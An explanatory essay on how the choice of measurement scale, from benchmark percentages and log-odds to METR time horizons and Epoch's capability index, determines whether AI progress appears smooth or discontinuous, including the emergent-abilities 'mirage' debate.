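# How the choice of scale decides whether AI progress looks smooth or sudden

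## What counts as a jump in AI capability, and what is it measured in?

A jump in AI capability, or discontinuity, is an advance that arrives well before the past trend implied it would. Researchers measure AI progress on many scales, from the percentage of test questions a model gets right to the length of the tasks it can finish. A new model can look like a jump on one scale and a routine step on another.

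People argued about jumps in AI long before today's language models, mostly because of the possible consequences. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes two. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) If one developer's system leapt far past all others, that developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to get its way against every rival. Deploying one particular system might also matter more than deploying any other, with no slightly weaker predecessor to learn from. Both outcomes arguably need a large jump, so the case for preparing for them depends on how likely one is. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for expecting a jump near AGI convincing, though it called the question open. By 2026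 the dispute had moved from forecasts to measurements. In November of that year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the progress of Anthropic's models had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

### Counting a jump in years

To learn how often technologies of any kind jump, the group collected historical records of ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and much else, and published them as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020. It needed one yardstick for metres, knots and kelvins alike, and it chose years:

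discontinuity = (new value − previous value) ÷ past rate per year − years since the previous value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new device reached 800 units five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years, meaning the device came 95 years early.

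Subtracting the elapsed years keeps a late catch-up from being counted as a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once, the result is zero. AI Impacts calculated the past rate as the average between the first and last data points of a period its researchers had picked, and they judged by eye whether the trend was a straight line or an exponential curve. They did not count records with fewer than two earlier data points, because there was no past trend to compare them with.

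The group ignored discontinuities of less than ten years, called those of 10 to 100 years moderate, and called those of at least 100 years large. The device in the example is therefore just barely moderate. The group separately labelled a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged it to be a clear break with a well-established trend. In AI Impacts' summary of the results, the Pyramid of Djoser is both large and robust. It was 62.5 metres tall, whereas the tallest structures had previously taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The next record-holder, the pyramid at Meidum, is large but not robust, because the trend after Djoser was unclear.

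AI Impacts studied 38 trends (37 according to the opening of its summary) and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a hundred years in 15. It traced the discontinuities that were both large and robust to ten events. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they regard these figures as something like an upper bound for technology in general.

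A trend can also change pace, which is different from a single result arriving early. In 1987 a newly discovered ceramic was found to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at more than 90 kelvins. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of 140 years. The record temperature also began to rise faster, from 0.41 kelvins a year before the discovery to 5.7 a year after it. The slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, was therefore about 14. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is also a slope ratio and does not describe any single model. In what AI Impacts describes as a quick look, 15 of its trends had changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a discontinuity.

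### Capability has no ton

This approach works well for ships because there is little room to dispute what a ton is. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts estimates that this jump represented around 400 years of progress, using Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for the earlier trend. A sceptic could still dispute the stand-in or the shape of the trend.

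Even with physical quantities, somebody has to decide what to measure. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and AI Impacts points out that a ship would have been quicker for a text of more than about 1,400 words. Speed still has a unit, though, once the historian has chosen between short and long messages.

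General capability loosely means how well a system does across the whole range of mental work. No one has found a unit that measures it the way tons measure the size of ships. Researchers instead measure things related to capability, each in its own units.

The simplest measure of AI capability is the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. This score cannot exceed 100%, however much models improve.

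Elo ratings, which come from chess, rank players by their results against one another. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten times for every loss. AI Impacts found that the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks, using a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI set the zero and the size of a point arbitrarily, by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. It intends equal steps to be equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 should count for as much as a rise from 140 to 150. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, adds the company's internal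 benchmarks and is the scale used for METR's figure of 1.9.

METR's preferred measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and finds the task length at which the model's fitted chance of success falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the task would take a person, and the model usually works several times faster.

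Pretraining loss, finally, measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well it performs tasks. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and the loss is the average penalty for predicting badly, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2, in natural-logarithm units, is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely next pieces.

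### Order, distance and ratio

Whether AI Impacts' calculation makes sense for any of these measures depends on the kind of scale the measure uses. The different kinds are usually explained with temperature.

Someone without a thermometer can still rank five summer days from coolest to hottest. The ranks form an ordinal scale, on which only order has meaning. The second day may have been a tenth of a degree warmer than the first, or fifteen degrees warmer. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences have meaning but ratios do not. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 300 kelvins is twice the temperature of 150 kelvins.

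AI Impacts' calculation divides the new gain by the usual gain per year. Both are differences, so the calculation needs at least an interval scale, and ranks alone are not enough. If the past trend is exponential, it needs a ratio scale, because "doubling" is meaningless without a true zero.

The same test score can be a ratio scale of one thing and only an ordinal scale of another. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly has answered twice as many as a model that answers 40, but it is not necessarily twice as able. Going from 60 to 80 may also be a bigger advance than going from 40 to 60, because the last twenty questions may be much harder. Hours raise the same difficulty. They are a ratio scale of how long people take to do a task, but people disagree about whether they are also a ratio scale of capability.

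Statisticians often convert success rates to log-odds (also called logits), the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.2. Elo ratings already use this kind of scale, since a gap in Elo points is the log-odds of winning (leaving draws aside) multiplied by a constant. Percentages and log-odds always rank two models on a test in the same order, but they give different distances between them, and AI Impacts' calculation depends on those distances.

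### One set of models, two pictures

The two best-known charts of AI progress show this disagreement. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. By June 2026 the record was 161, which ProPakistani reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Scores therefore rose 20 points in 14 months and then 11 points in 10 months, which is close to a straight line and, if anything, slightly slower at the end.

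Measured in hours, progress looks very different. The longest time horizon rose from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about twelve hours. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. The successive gains were therefore nearly three hours, then seven, then roughly thirty.

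The longest of these figures are uncertain. METR's older task set contained few tasks that take a person more than a day, and Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable, and the November measurements use a set with longer tasks. But the upward trend does not depend on one or two models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months.

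Both charts cover the leading models of the same few companies, and their results are closely related. When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. If that relationship held at every level, 5 points would add one hour to a one-hour horizon and 16 hours to a 16-hour horizon. Models that gained the same number of points every year would then form a straight line in Epoch AI's chart and an ever steeper curve in a chart of hours. An analyst who applied AI Impacts' calculation to the points would find each new model exactly on schedule, but would find repeated jumps if they used hours and measured past progress in hours per year.

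## Which changes of scale leave a jump as it was, and which do not?

Converting hours into ECI points can make a jump disappear, whereas converting hours into minutes only changes the numbers on the axis. Which conversions leave a jump unchanged depends on whether the past trend is a straight line or an exponential curve.

A linear rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A monotone transformation is any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order, though it may stretch some gaps between them and shrink others. Linear rescalings are one kind of monotone transformation, but many others, such as taking logarithms, are not linear.

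### On a straight-line trend, the unit and the zero cancel

Suppose the record stood at y0 in year t0, and a new model raises it to y1 in year t1. If the record had been rising by r a year, AI Impacts' formula reads

discontinuity = (y1 − y0) ÷ r − (t1 − t0)

If we multiply every score by a and add b, the new gain is (a × y1 + b) − (a × y0 + b), which equals a × (y1 − y0). The past rate r is also a gain divided by a number of years, so it becomes a × r. Dividing the gain by the rate cancels a, and the elapsed time does not change, so the discontinuity is the same number of years as before.

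The device that went from 600 to 800 units on a trend of 2 units a year is an example. If we triple every measurement and add 50, the device goes from 1,850 to 2,450 on a trend of 6 units a year. The gain of 600 still equals 100 years of progress on the trend, and the device still comes 95 years early.

The slope ratio also stays the same, because the change of scale multiplies the rates before and after the chosen date by the same factor, a. This holds whether the analyst draws a line between the end points or fits one by least squares.

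Epoch AI's decision to fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 therefore doesn't affect a straight-line comparison of rates. If it had fixed them at 0 and 1 instead, the June 2026 record of 161 would have been 1.55, but the pace over the last ten months would still have been about 0.77 times the pace over the fourteen months before. Turning a scale upside down doesn't change the comparison either. Replacing accuracy with error rate, which is 100% minus accuracy, reverses the sign of both the gain and the past rate, so their ratio stays the same.

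Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if no permissible change of scale alters whether it is true. One of their examples uses daily maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second, in Celsius as well as Fahrenheit. The conversion changes the ratio of two temperatures but not the ratio of two differences, and the discontinuity on a straight-line trend depends on a ratio of two differences.

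Only straight-line rescalings leave the jumps in every series unchanged. Suppose an order-preserving rescaling f never alters a discontinuity. Take three models released a year apart, with scores of c, c + h and c + 2h. The third is exactly on trend, so it must still be on trend after the rescaling. The step from f(c) to f(c + h) must therefore equal the step from f(c + h) to f(c + 2h). This holds for any c and h, so f must turn equal steps into equal steps everywhere on the scale, and the only order-preserving functions that do so are straight lines.

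The size of a jump can therefore be stated without naming a scale only if the candidate scales are linear rescalings of one another. Percentages, log-odds and hours are not. Other sciences often have the same problem. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) criticise a published claim that cash gifts brought people in poorer countries three times more happiness than people in richer ones, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the many existing measures of happiness to be linear rescalings of each other.

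### On an exponential trend, the zero matters

AI Impacts treats a trend as linear if it does not curve upward, and leans towards calling it exponential in ambiguous cases. For an exponential trend the calculation becomes

discontinuity = ln(y1 ÷ y0) ÷ g − (t1 − t0)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the amount by which ln y had been rising each year. Because ln(y1 ÷ y0) equals ln y1 − ln y0, this is the straight-line formula applied to the logarithms of the scores. Deciding that a trend is exponential is already a choice of scale.

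Multiplying every score by a still leaves a jump unchanged on an exponential trend, because a cancels in y1 ÷ y0. Raising every score to a positive power p also leaves it unchanged. The logarithm of y to the power p is p × ln y, so the newest gain and the past rate are both multiplied by p. Astronomers would therefore find the same discontinuity on an exponential trend whether they recorded the largest telescope by the diameter of its mirror or by the mirror's area, which is proportional to the diameter squared. On a linear trend, the size of the discontinuity would depend on which measure they used. Diameters of 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years put the last telescope 1.7 years ahead of a linear trend, and their squares put it 5.4 years ahead.

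Luce and Narens (1983) describe the usual scales of classical physics as log-interval scales, which permit only multiplying by a positive number and raising to a positive power. The logarithm of such a scale is an ordinary interval scale, which is why the exponential formula works on it.

Adding a constant to every score can change the size of a jump. Suppose four models, released one year apart, score 10, 20, 40 and 80. The scores double every year, so the last model is exactly on the exponential trend and the discontinuity is zero. Adding 100 to each score gives 110, 120, 140 and 180. The past rate is now ln(140 ÷ 110) ÷ 2, or 0.1206 a year. The last gain is ln(180 ÷ 140), or 0.2513, which is 2.08 years of progress at the past rate. It took one year, so the last model comes about 1.1 years early.

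This can easily happen with a real test. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about a quarter of the questions right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, mentions this 25% floor. Suppose the test has 400 questions and four successive models answer 110, 120, 140 and 180 correctly. An analyst who counts correct answers finds a jump of 1.1 years. Another analyst changes only the zero point, subtracting the 100 correct answers expected from guessing. That leaves 10, 20, 40 and 80, which show no jump.

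Moving the zero can also put a model behind the trend. Subtracting 5 from the original series gives 5, 15, 35, 75, which puts the last model 0.2 years behind the exponential trend. Adding 1,000 instead of 100 puts it 1.6 years ahead. As the added constant grows, the lead approaches 1.7 years, the value the straight-line formula gives for the original scores. This happens because a logarithm is almost straight over a range that is small compared with its distance from zero.

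An exponential trend therefore needs a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. The Kelvin scale has such a zero, at absolute zero. The figure for the ceramic superconductor of 1987 is 90 kelvins, or −183 °C, and a negative number has no ordinary logarithm, so the trend can't be calculated in Celsius. ECI points have no such zero either, so a claim that the index grew by 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is meaningless.

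### Other changes of scale reweight the steps

Most of the conversions that matter for AI are neither linear nor powers. Their effect is easiest to see with calculus. Write y(t) for the score at time t and z(t) = f(y(t)) for the same score after a smooth rescaling f. The chain rule gives the new rate of progress:

z′ = f′(y) × y′

Here f′(y) is the slope of the rescaling at the score y, and it acts as a weight. Where f is steep, one point on the old scale counts for a lot on the new one, and where f is nearly flat it counts for little. Differentiating again gives the acceleration:

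z″ = f′(y) × y″ + f″(y) × (y′)²

The term with y″ is the original acceleration multiplied by a weight. The term with f″ appears only because that weight varies along the scale. A linear rescaling has the same weight everywhere, so f″ is zero and steady progress stays steady. Any other smooth rescaling has a non-zero f″ somewhere, and steady progress there will seem to speed up or slow down. The effect is proportional to the square of the pace.

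Converting log-odds into a success rate p multiplies each small gain by p × (1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same small gain in log-odds therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1% or 99%. If models gain log-odds at a constant rate, their success rate will rise faster and faster until it reaches 50%, then more and more slowly.

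Researchers have separate scores and not smooth curves, but the same reweighting applies exactly. Call N the number of years of past progress that the newest step contains, before subtracting the years it took. Then

new N = old N × (average weight over the newest step ÷ average weight over the past trend)

The average weight over a stretch is its length on the new scale divided by its length on the old one. Changing the scale multiplies the slope ratio by the average weight after the chosen date divided by the average weight before it. METR's 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic's models would vanish on a scale that gave recent AECI points a little over half the weight of earlier ones, and would grow to 3.8-fold if recent points had twice the weight.

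People who build benchmarks set such weights whenever they choose questions, usually without intending to. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* compares benchmark scores to a funhouse mirror that stretches some regions of capability and compresses others. Its example is FrontierMath, which it describes as a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden rise of 20 percentage points there means the model solved 60 more problems. The score alone doesn't show whether better training improved the model's mathematics in general or the model picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

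The number of questions in each band of a test can make a model look years ahead of trend. Suppose models improve by the same amount every year, and each year's improvement brings a new band of questions within reach. If the four bands hold 10, 10, 10 and 40 questions, the scores will be 10, 20, 30 and 70. At the earlier rate of 10 points a year, a score of 70 would take seven years, so the fourth model appears three years early. If every band held 10 questions, the fourth model would score 40 and be on trend.

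A change of scale has also reversed a judgment about real AI systems. In *More on progress in image recognition*, srconstantin (2017) withdrew an earlier claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down. The claim was based on shrinking gains in percentage accuracy. The blogger had since come to prefer the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises steadily when the error rate falls by the same proportion every year.

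### Any rising series can be made straight

A choice of weights can change the shape of a single list of rising scores almost without limit. If each model scores strictly higher than the one before it, we can give each model a new score equal to its release date, so a model released halfway through 2025 gets 2025.5. Joining these points with straight lines gives a new score to every old score in between. The new scale is continuous, and it keeps the old order because later models had higher scores. On this scale, progress runs at exactly one unit a year, and no model is ahead of or behind the trend.

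A change of scale that preserves the order of the models can produce a jump of any size. If we keep the release dates as scores but add 50 to the scores of one chosen model and every later model, the order stays the same. Progress before the chosen model still runs at one unit a year, so that model now comes exactly 50 years early. Any other positive number would work too. Subtracting a number instead makes the model late, but only up to a limit, because it must still score higher than its predecessor. If it came out a year after its predecessor, it can be almost a year late, but not a full year. An order-preserving scale can therefore give a step any discontinuity greater than minus the time the step took.

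Suppes and Zinnes stress that an order-preserving rescaling need not follow any simple equation, and they give an example that sends 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −5, 5, 289 and 993. If the original numbers were the scores of four models released a year apart, they would form a straight line. After the rescaling, scores rise by an average of (289 + 5) ÷ 2, or 147, a year over the first three models, then by 704 with the fourth. At the earlier rate that last gain would have taken 4.8 years, so the fourth model comes 3.8 years early.

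Knowing which of two gains was bigger, without knowing by how much, would help but would not determine the size of a jump. Suppes and Zinnes also discuss rescalings that keep differences in order of size, such as one that changes 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 15. If these are the scores of four models released a year apart, the last model is 1.7 years ahead of a straight-line trend on the original scale and 4 years ahead on the new one.

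A scale isn't sensible just because it turns a series into a straight line. A scale on which the Pyramid of Djoser fits the earlier trend would have to drastically shrink the 49.5 metres between the old record and the new one, and anyone could object by measuring the heights directly. General capability can't be measured directly, so an objection to a strange scale needs some other basis.

School tests have the same weakness, and economists have measured how much it matters. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked whether the reading gap between black and white American children grows during the first years of school. They measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread within a grade. In a national survey of 11,414 children, the gap in published scores was about 0.4 when children entered kindergarten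 and about 0.75 near the end of third grade.

Bond and Lang then searched for smooth, order-preserving rescalings that would make this growth as small or as large as possible. On one scale the gap grew by 0.05, from 0.46 to 0.51. On another it started at 0.11 and grew by 0.62. In a second survey, with a different reading test, they did not require the rescalings to be smooth. The gap had grown from 0.25 to 0.61 on the published scale, but the rescalings could make it shrink by 0.18 or grow by 0.52.

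The most extreme scales resembled staircases, with nearly constant scores inside each tier and a large jump between tiers. The economists thought such scales were probably implausible, but noted that tests with proficiency cut-offs work in a similar way. They also noted that using percentile ranks does not avoid the problem of choosing a scale, because converting scores to percentiles is another monotone transformation.

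Their results were limited because the same rescaling had to apply to thousands of children, and dividing by the spread of scores kept the gap from growing without bound. A list of record-breaking AI models constrains the scale far less. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the steps don't overlap on the scale, and a rescaling can change the size of each one independently.

The choice of scale also affects comparisons between two developers. If one lab's models improve by more points than another's, a different scale can often make the two gains equal. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) discuss the equivalent problem in psychology, which Loftus pointed out in 1978. A difference in gains remains under every monotone transformation only if the two lines cross, and Wagenmakers and colleagues suspect that most experimental psychologists have forgotten this.

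### A true break survives, but a list of scores cannot show one

Mathematicians use "discontinuity" more strictly than AI Impacts does. They call a curve discontinuous at a moment if it goes from one value to another without passing through the values between. Every continuous, strictly increasing change of scale preserves this kind of break. Suppose a score approaches 40 just before noon and is 60 from noon onwards. After a rescaling f, the score approaches f(40) and then is f(60), which is larger because f is strictly increasing. A continuous rescaling also cannot create a break, because a continuous function of a continuous curve is continuous.

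The scores of released models cannot show that a jump occurred regardless of scale, because one can always draw a continuous curve, however steep, between any two dated scores. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), a paper on the limits of statistical tests, deals with a related difficulty for noisy data. It considers, among other cases, designs in which economists look for a sudden change at a cut-off. Steep continuous curves can approximate a sudden step so closely that tests lose their power to tell the two apart.

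Models are released on particular days, so the frontier, meaning the best score that any model has reached by a given date, stays flat until a better model comes out and then jumps. Under the strict definition, every new record is therefore a break on every scale, even if it beats the old one by only a hundredth of a point. A smooth curve drawn through the same releases has no breaks at all. People care about how large the jump was, and that depends on the scale.

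A smooth rescaling also preserves a sudden change of pace. Suppose the rate of progress changes abruptly at some moment while the score stays continuous. The score is practically the same just before and just after that moment, so the rescaling multiplies both rates by the same factor and leaves their ratio at that moment unchanged.

This protection weakens as an analyst averages over longer periods. If a model's log-odds rise by 1 a year from −3 to −1, and by 2 a year after that, the true slope ratio is 2. In percentage points, the ratio of average rates over two years on each side of the change is 3.1. Over a tenth of a year on each side, or about five weeks, it is 2.1. But no developer releases enough models in five weeks to fit a line on each side, so researchers average over many months and the scale matters again.

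### One series on four scales

Even scales in common use can show the same progress differently. Imagine five models, released a year apart, whose log-odds of success on some test are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Their success rates are about 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. Besides log-odds and percentages, an analyst might plot the natural logarithm of the success rate ("log accuracy") or minus the natural logarithm of the error rate. All four scales rise as models improve, so they rank the five models identically.

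On the percentage-point scale, the success rate rose from 1.80% to 26.89% over the first three years, or 8.37 points a year. The last model added 23.11 points in one year, which is 2.76 years of progress at that rate, so it came about 1.8 years early. The table gives the same calculation for each scale, using the average rate since the first model.

| | Log-odds | Success rate (%) | Log accuracy | Minus log of error rate |
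|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | −4 | 1.80 | −4.018 | 0.018 |
| Year 1 | −3 | 4.74 | −3.049 | 0.049 |
| Year 2 | −2 | 11.92 | −2.127 | 0.127 |
| Year 3 | −1 | 26.89 | −1.313 | 0.313 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 50.00 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Past rate per year | 1 | 8.37 | 0.902 | 0.0984 |
| Last gain | 1 | 23.11 | 0.620 | 0.3799 |
| Last gain in years of progress | 1.00 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 3.86 |
| Discontinuity in years | 0 | +1.8 | −0.3 | +2.9 |

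The last model is exactly on time in log-odds, early in percentage points, slightly late in log accuracy, and earliest of all in minus the log of the error rate. A small gain in log-odds raises log accuracy by that gain times the failure rate, which falls from 98% to 50% over the series, so later gains count for less. The same gain raises minus the log of the error rate by the gain times the success rate, which rises from 2% to 50%, so later gains count for far more. The two weights add up to one, and the two scores add up to the log-odds in every row of the table.

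In percentage points, the models of years 2, 3 and 4 each arrive earlier than expected from the average rate up to that point, by 1.4, 2.0 and 1.8 years. Someone tracking this test in percentages would see a jump every year, even though the log-odds followed a straight line throughout.

None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it reports a discontinuity, but only because the models are a year apart. If the same five scores had come a decade apart, every discontinuity would be ten times as large. The last jump would then be a moderate discontinuity of 18 years in percentage points and 29 years in minus the log of the error rate. In log-odds the discontinuity would still be zero, and in log accuracy the last score would be 3 years late.

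An analyst who insists on percentages must still choose the shape of the trend. The percentages curve upward, so the rules of AI Impacts favour an exponential trend in the success rate, which is a straight line in log accuracy. Against that trend, the analyst would find the last model 0.3 years late instead of 1.8 years early.

The verdicts change again if the log-odds keep rising by 1 a year to reach 4, which takes the success rate from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and finally 98%. Measured against a trend that starts at the 50% model, the 98% model is 0.8 years late in percentage points and 0.9 years late in log accuracy, but 0.2 years early in minus the log of the error rate. In log-odds it is on time, like every model before it.

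## Were the sudden abilities of larger language models made by the scoring rule?

The best-known experimental dispute about scale and jumps concerns language models of different sizes. The charts in this dispute plot a test score against the size of the model or the computation used to train it, rather than the date. A discontinuity on such a chart can't be measured in years, but changing the scale used for the score still changes how large the step between two model sizes looks relative to the other steps, as it does for steps between years.

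Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, got almost nothing right in a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. Nobody could have predicted these improvements by extending the trend from smaller models, and Wei and colleagues warned that risks might appear in the same way.

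Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring was partly responsible. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answer, which improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought the scoring was an incomplete explanation, because sudden rises also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category or an option.

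### Success on many steps is a power of success on one

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden abilities came mainly from the scoring rule. They started from the loss, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If its loss on the correct token is ℓ, it gives that token a probability of p = exp(−ℓ), so a smooth fall in loss means a smooth rise in p.

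Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the test counts it only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

chance of a perfect answer = p × p × … × p = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the rule gives these results:

| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
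| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 90% adds 35 percentage points to the share of perfect answers. Raising it from 90% to 95%, an improvement one-eighth as large, adds another 25 points.

Steady progress per token can therefore look like a jump. Suppose five models of increasing size get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of tokens right. They will get 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% of ten-token answers right. The last gain is 6.8 times the average of the three earlier gains, although per-token accuracy rises by the same 10 percentage points each time.

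The logarithm of p^L is L × ln p, so on a log scale a longer answer only multiplies the score by a constant. If the trend is a straight line, this leaves the size of every jump unchanged relative to the trend.

Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification, as the paper acknowledges. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few answers, more of its answers will be perfect than the rule predicts. With 90% of tokens right, as many as 90% of ten-token answers could be perfect, instead of 35%. The rule also applies to any task with several necessary steps, such as a long calculation. If the steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

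### Rescoring old results and making new jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only perfect answers, success on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer.

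"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested models on more questions while keeping the strict scoring rule. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will usually look completely incapable. On larger tests, all the models did better than chance, and their accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the power rule predicts.

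The researchers next surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They used a statistic that compares a model family's total rise in score with the typical step between neighbouring sizes. It flagged possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, two rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact match, and a rule that gives a model 1 point if it puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. This percentage would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules produced the jumps if the same two rules were also used for most of the tasks.

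Comparing scoring rules on the same tasks avoids that problem. When the researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. One family of small networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Another family read handwritten digits and improved at an ordinary pace as the networks grew, but its score jumped when the researchers gave credit only for reading every digit correctly in sets of up to ten.

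These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, and that it probably did so in some published cases. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper, however, says that large models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

### Rescaling a score or recording something else

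The debate conflates rescaling scores, which changes the gaps between models but adds no information, with switching to a score that records something new.

The experiment with handwritten digits rescales the networks' accuracy on single digits. If a network reads each digit correctly with probability p, and the digits are independent, it reads ten in a row correctly with probability p^10. Each number determines the other, and both rank the networks in the same order.

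Exact match and edit distance can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gets nine out of ten digits right in every answer, while another gets half its answers perfectly right and every digit wrong in the rest. The first model gets more digits right (90% against 50%) but fewer exact matches (0% against 50%). An order-preserving change of scale cannot reverse a ranking, so edit distance must contain information that exact match leaves out.

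Rescaling also cannot separate equal scores, so two small models that both score exactly zero remain tied on every scale. A flat stretch at zero can disappear only if researchers gather more information, by asking more questions or examining the answers more closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which an underlying score rises gradually with size but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The result jumps from 0 to 1, and nobody can reconstruct the gradual rise from the zeros and ones.

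The arithmetic experiment found real, gradual improvement in GPT-3's answers that the original score had missed. Whether that improvement matters depends on what people want from the answers.

### Partial credit and perfect answers

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that users want exact success on many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any way of doing so would be arbitrary. A smoother score would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict exact success in larger models, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

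Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows in advance which steps a solution needs, so researchers cannot measure progress on each step and multiply the chances of success. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the related objection that knowing a metric can produce a sudden jump does not let researchers predict when it will come.

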